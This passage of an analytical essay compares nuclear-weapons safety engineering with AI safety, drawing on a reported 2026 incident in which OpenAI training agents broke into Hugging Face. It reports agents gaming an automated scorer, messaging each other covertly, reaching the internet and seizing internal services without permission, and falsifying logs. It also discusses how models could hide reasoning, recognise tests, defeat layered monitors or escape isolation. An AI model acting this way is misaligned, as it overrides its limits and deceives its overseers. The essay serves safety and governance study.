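Engineers can address causes like these by removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding cheating. The incident also supports the gradualists' prediction that dangerous tendencies will appear in models too clumsy to hide them. The agents attacked within days instead of waiting until they were strong, and they wrote down what they were doing.

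OpenAI found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use. This is reassuring about today's products, but it tells us much less about a system that would wait until it expected to succeed. The two sides disagree about whether such instructions would restrain that system.

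### How the story changed

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test. The agents expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026) at the end of July, had wrongly reported that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. A journalist at Platformer wrote that the finding corrected an error he had been making since the attack.

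The correction matters in practice because a company that thought its agents were trying to get the answers would hide the answers better, which would have had little effect on agents that already had them. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as the independent one, still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

The outside review had limits too. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published, although they said they had disclosed any important removals. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, so the explanation based on training rests on OpenAI's word. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

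The records were not fully reliable, a problem that investigators of bomber crashes did not have with wreckage. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. There was far too much material for the three researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

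### The warnings before July

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the breach. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around its network restrictions after receiving a task it could not complete. Other agents soon began leaving messages for each other. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around that time a team at OpenAI saw both kinds of activity.

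On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to send messages.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how important the message board was, and it accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

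Hugging Face itself discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, after other agents had broken into more of OpenAI's systems and set off an alarm. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for.

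*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay by a commentator, argues that the wider world had also ignored nearly every warning over the previous nine months. It begins with Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state hacking group had used the company's software to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. The incident was a good warning about what AI could do in a cyberattack. But people had directed it, so it was weak evidence of whether agents would attack without instructions.

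### Models that recognise tests

The agents in July knew they were taking a test, and some had read the research paper that described it. As far as investigators could tell, the agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, not the people who might read the transcripts later. A future model that expected people to check its work could put the same effort into deceiving them.

A model that recognises tests also makes good results harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 tests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on its rate of misbehaviour. If it recognises nine out of ten of those tests and always behaves well when it does, only 300 tests count as evidence, and the limit rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on its rate of misbehaviour outside tests.

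In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained a model to stop taking covert actions, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they recognised a test, so they could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Investigators learned most about the July agents from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This reasoning was remarkably explicit, even about the agents' plans to deceive the scorer. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of such reasoning and wants the monitoring to cover all work in which models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within thirty minutes that a serious alert is false.

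That monitoring is useful only while models keep writing down what they intend. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it could learn to hide the intention and go on cheating. OpenAI is also increasing the training that discourages unsafe behaviour. If that training penalises what monitors find in the reasoning, the monitors will raise fewer alarms whether the models improve or just stop writing down their plans. Developers could more easily tell which had happened if they kept some monitors out of training, so that models never learned to satisfy them.

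### Pauses and the next release

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigate an alert but let the test continue, 27 June | Agents breach Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | It stops all work on the main model involved, 25 July | 5 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | It begins releasing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 45 |
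| Another agent gets past a network restriction, 20 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause, by 25 September | 5 at most |

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said the company had permanently deactivated the model, according to the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for upcoming products for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

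OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers eight days after publishing its report on the breach. Astra was not the model that had led the attack, but the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on a model from the same family. OpenAI says that model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The company had strengthened its monitoring by the time it released Astra, but outsiders had not checked whether the changes to training had removed the cause.

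The response in September was stronger. After an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a release because of internal tests is the kind of learning from small failures that gradualists hope for.

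Other measures dealt with honest reporting. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could follow a problem from training onwards, instead of spending six days on the records after an incident. On 29 September six technology companies and President Trump signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Altman had told reporters in Washington that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but said the "right version matters a lot".

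The companies acted very fast compared with the weapons programme, where older bombs went without ENDS for more than a decade. But those bombs changed little while officials delayed, and AI companies replace their models within months. The time a company needs to understand a failure should therefore be compared with the time until its next release. A full independent inquiry that began on 20 July and took two months would have ended on 20 September, seventeen days after OpenAI began releasing Astra and the same day that another agent got past its restrictions.

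## Which nuclear safety methods carry over to AI

Some specialists reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because of several differences, including how quickly companies replace their models.

### The case against the comparison

In 2023 Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, objected that these inspections work because nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is mostly software, has uses everywhere, and can spread freely once a developer publishes it.

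They also argued that nuclear weapons had posed a "known, quantifiable" danger from early on, while there was no hard evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. But the nuclear danger is still hard to quantify. Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere, and one model's estimates of the yearly risk of an accidental war differed by a factor of 350. Hiroshima did prove that one bomb could destroy a city, and there is no comparable proof for AI. But waiting for such proof makes sense only if people would survive to act on it.

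*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, stresses that companies own most AI technology. In 2023 they built 51 notable AI models, while governments built two. A country can run a power reactor without making bomb fuel, but no similar line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A model that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training.

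AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, while the best AI systems may be outdated by the time governments agree on limits.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Klyman and Piliero accept that developers need large numbers of them to train a leading model, and that the United States and China control most of the supply. Governments could therefore monitor chips as they monitor nuclear material. But chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to find, and someone who steals a trained model does not need the chips used to train it.

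These are strong objections to copying the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but they are less relevant to whether an organisation that already has a dangerous technology can keep it from causing a disaster. Even Klyman and Piliero want governments to warn each other about AI incidents and large training runs, as a naval agreement required American and Soviet ships to announce dangerous manoeuvres. The two governments had already used the same idea in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

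*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that many of those lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. People can learn something useful by discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why. They can also learn from nuclear policies that failed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Governments that are behind in AI may react the same way to a proposal that would keep them behind.

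Hatz reviewed only works that already drew on nuclear history for advice, so their authors were likely to consider it useful. Her main point still holds if the differences are specific. The studies of safety rules she reviewed draw mainly on nuclear power and other regulated industries such as aviation, not on warheads. Each safety method used for warheads has to be compared with AI separately.

### Fail-safe design

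ENDS relies on known physics and passive parts to keep a warhead safe in an accident. For example, a fire melts a capacitor, which disables the weapon without anyone having to act.

Nobody can point to a part of a trained AI model that every harmful action must pass through. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Some researchers are trying to translate those numbers into components that people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that this work cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

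Developers have more control over the computers around the model than over the model itself, since a model cannot use a network connection that does not exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company restricted what models can do during training and cut the training cluster off from the internet. These restrictions resemble the sealed region around a warhead's detonators. OpenAI also wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody answers a serious alert in time. Like the weak link in a warhead, this would stop the system without anyone having to act. But the pause works only if a monitor has raised the alert, whereas the weak link is a capacitor that melts in a fire even if nobody notices the fire.

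A fire also does not search for gaps, and a warhead's strong link usually locks after one wrong attempt. AI agents can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a large group of agents makes 20,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86%

A barrier around AI agents therefore has to be far more reliable per attempt than one around a warhead, or it has to lock after a few failed attempts.

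Isolation is also easiest to maintain before an AI product is useful. Warhead designers needed only a few openings in their barrier, but customers want an agent that can read their files, run programs and visit websites. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training. When it gives a model wider access, it depends more on alignment, which it says it cannot yet fully rely on to prevent harm.

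Engineers who want stronger barriers also face a complaint similar to the military's old one about reliability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research.

### Several safeguards at once

Weapon engineers multiplied the failure rates of separate switches to support a claimed combined failure rate of one in a million. OpenAI also combines layers of protection so that it does not depend on any single one. In August the main layers were alignment, monitoring and security. If each layer failed independently in one of every hundred dangerous situations, all three would fail together in one of every million.

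They are unlikely to be independent, because the same model can attack more than one of them. Suppose that in a tenth of alignment failures the model hides its intentions and looks for a way out. Suppose the monitor then misses half of these cases, and the model escapes its isolated environment in a fifth of those. The chance of losing all three layers is now at least:

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10,000

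That is a hundred times the original figure. The numbers are invented to illustrate a real weakness. A crash can defeat several safeguards at once by accident, but a capable model might work out which ones are blocking it.

Monitors can also share the faults of the models they check. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If the monitor and the agent come from the same family, their shared training may cause both to miss the same behaviour. The investigators of the July breach faced a related problem when they used one of the models involved to read the records.

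Weapon designers tried to use two different kinds of strong link. An AI company could use a monitor from another developer, or one that examines something other than the agent's written words. OpenAI already uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. This monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

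AI developers can test whether two safeguards share faults much more easily than weapon engineers could. They could plant 100,000 examples of bad behaviour and show them to two monitors. If each monitor missed 1 percent and their errors were independent, both would miss about ten of the same examples. If they both missed 300, the pair would be far weaker than their separate miss rates suggest. Sandia's engineers could not expect to see enough failed switches to make this comparison. Planted examples may still be easier to spot than the actions of a model that is trying to avoid detection, so the monitors might do worse in real use.

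### Certifying a system without a full-scale test

American laboratories can judge warheads without exploding them because they have records of past tests, equations that describe most of what happens, and designs close to ones that worked. QMU, their method of comparing a weapon's margin with the uncertainty about it, depends on all three.

AI companies have almost the opposite kind of evidence. They can test the actual system they intend to release, even millions of times. But they have never tested a system that could defeat its overseers, and they have no equation that predicts how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. A company could measure how far below a dangerous level a model scores on a test, but it would still have to estimate how much the score might change if the model had recognised the test or if someone gave it better tools. That estimate may be too uncertain for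 the margin to be much evidence of safety.

Some researchers have therefore turned to safety cases, which other dangerous industries use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might claim, for example, that an agent cannot cause serious damage during training. The developer would break this claim into smaller ones, such as that the agent cannot reach the internet and that staff would stop it if it did, and attach evidence to each.

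*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain in this way why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Walske did give weapon designers a numerical limit, although nobody could confirm that a whole warhead met it.

OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the day its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public. OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability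 brings unexpected complexity.

The guidelines respond closely to what went wrong in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if that rate passes a set level. They should have partly trained versions of the new model attack its isolated environment, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The programs that score a model's work should not see its written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions there.

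Other rules set out who can challenge or stop a training run. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI requires someone outside the team that wrote the safety case to write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Weapon safety committees also let dissenters put their objections in writing, which helped one civilian force the Navy to correct its Polaris missiles. But he worked for a different agency from the officers he opposed, while the OpenAI reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model.

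The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the full list would be a great improvement on current practice, but that a company could do everything on it and still not have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One reason was that the guidelines work by listing risks, and a list can leave out the one that matters, just as the designers of Castle Bravo left a reaction out of their calculation. He also wanted companies to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave it up for strategic reasons.

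The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them perfectly and still release an unsafe product. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. If a company writes, reviews and approves its own safety case, outsiders still have to trust the company. In September OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules with independent assessments and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

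By 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggested defining the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words.

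Perplexity is easy to calculate, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's own figures, which come from its internal code, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits.

### Cheap tests and frequent failures

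People can repeat AI's less serious failures on purpose, which is a large advantage over nuclear weapons. Investigators of the Palomares accident could not drop the same bomb again with a better safety device. OpenAI did something close to that when it replayed situations in which a model had taken misaligned actions, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the actions, and staff judged the ones it missed to be minor.

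Rare failures are also easier to test for in software. Supporting a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million takes about three million trials, which weapon accidents would have taken 300,000 years to provide. A company running one-minute tests on 1,000 copies of a model could finish that many in about fifty hours.

Three million tests would show that the model is safe in situations like the tests, provided it does not behave differently when it detects a test. Replaying old failures has a similar limit, because a safeguard that catches last month's behaviour may miss a new kind. The count has to start again with each new model, as it did with each new warhead, but AI companies can feasibly repeat the tests. They can also start with smaller training runs, as OpenAI did in August while it kept its largest planned run on hold.

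Cheap testing therefore works well for finding faults that companies see every day or already know how to look for. It helps much less with a system that behaves well until it has a good chance of taking control.

### Locks for a system that can act

Permissive action links (PALs) keep people who lack the code from arming a nuclear weapon. They don't have to guard against the weapon itself. An AI system might try to get around a similar lock by finding the code, misleading the person who holds it or copying itself to computers in another building.

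Locks like those on nuclear weapons could protect an AI model from thieves. A company can encrypt the model and require two people to approve any transfer. These measures matter more for AI than for warheads in one respect, because a thief can run as many copies of a stolen model as the available computers allow.

The locks offer much less protection against a model that its owner has properly switched on. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done, and sometimes continued a task without asking permission, according to thezvi's account of reporting in the *Wall Street Journal*. If two people approve an action based on the model's own description of it, the second approval may add little. People also could not check thousands of agent actions an hour as carefully as two officers can check a launch order, which they almost never receive.

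Sandia's practice of attacking its own locks carries over better. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated systems and contact agents they are not supposed to reach. At Sandia, an engineer who knew the locks well found a weakness that outside specialists had missed, so a model that knows OpenAI's software might also make a good attacker. However, the engineer wanted to report what he found, while a model with the goal of escaping would have a reason to hide the best route.

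### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to competition between states over AI. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Fujimoto and Benz describe MAIM as a regime in which rivals use preventive sabotage against any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Each government would expect such a bid to fail, so none would try.

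A threat to damage a rival's data centre is in some ways more believable than a nuclear threat, because a government that carries it out does not face the certain destruction of its own cities. If the government acts on a false alarm, it will probably destroy some computers rather than start a nuclear war, although a badly damaged rival might respond with force.

But MAIM works only while AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. This reverses a central lesson of nuclear strategy, that each side is safer when the other's weapons can survive an attack. If a government believes sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping a rival's project today, but only 20 percent after the rival moves its computers underground next year, it has a strong reason to attack now, even if it is unsure what the project is for. The rival can see this and has a reason to move underground sooner.

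Hatz reports that Seth Baum and colleagues proposed a different form of deterrence in 2022, in which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure. If those threats worked, they would protect the targets that must stay exposed for MAIM to work.

Governments would also have to recognise a bid for dominance early enough to stop it. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage would have to come before the dangerous system existed. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could use neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent measurement that could reveal a harmful outcome from AI in advance. Sabotage might also come too late, since wrecking a data centre does not erase copies of a model stored elsewhere.

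A study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (also summarised by Hatz) suggests that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each was vulnerable to the other. Governments have not yet reached a similar understanding of what would make competition in AI stable. Without one, a state might mistake a rival's sabotage for an ordinary act of war when it was meant as a message about AI.

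### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Governments can also make each other's technology safer. The United States shared permissive action link (PAL) technology with the Soviet Union because Americans had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wanted to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety device that a country would want its competitors to use.

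In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when such sharing works by comparing cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. For more complex devices, specialists from both countries have to work together closely because a description is not enough, and each side then risks exposing sensitive information about its own weapons.

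Ding infers that cooperation on AI safety, including any permissive action link for AI, would face the same limits. A rule such as keeping scoring programs away from a model's written reasoning is easy to share. OpenAI has already published it, and a Chinese company could adopt it without trusting anyone. Helping that company show that a monitor works on its most advanced model would be much harder, because the helpers would need to examine the model and might learn how to copy or attack it. So the methods that rivals can share most easily may not be the ones that matter most for dangerous systems.

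Better safety technology can also encourage people to take more risks. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety could increase the overall danger, because competitors used the improvements to deploy immature systems sooner. Nuclear specialists have similarly worried that helping an adversary make its weapons safer could allow it to keep them ready for use. In both cases, the help is more useful if the rival agrees not to use it to speed up deployment.

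| Nuclear method | What made it work | How far AI has that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe design | Known physics and passive parts | Missing inside the model, available in its hardware, network connections and permissions |
| Several safeguards | Failures with separate causes | Doubtful when one model can attack several safeguards or a monitor shares its faults |
| Certification without full-scale tests | Past explosions, understood equations and similar designs | No past test of the worst failure, but plenty of direct tests of ordinary behaviour |
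| Study of lesser accidents | Wreckage, and designs that stayed in service for decades | More failures and cheap repetition, but less time before the next model |
| Launch controls | A weapon with no aims of its own | Useful against thieves, weaker against a model already running |
| Deterrence | Forces that survive an attack, and attacks that are hard to miss | Weak, because MAIM needs vulnerable projects and early detection |
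| Sharing safety technology | Simple devices, or enough trust to work together on complex ones | Good for general methods, poor for checks that expose a company's best model |
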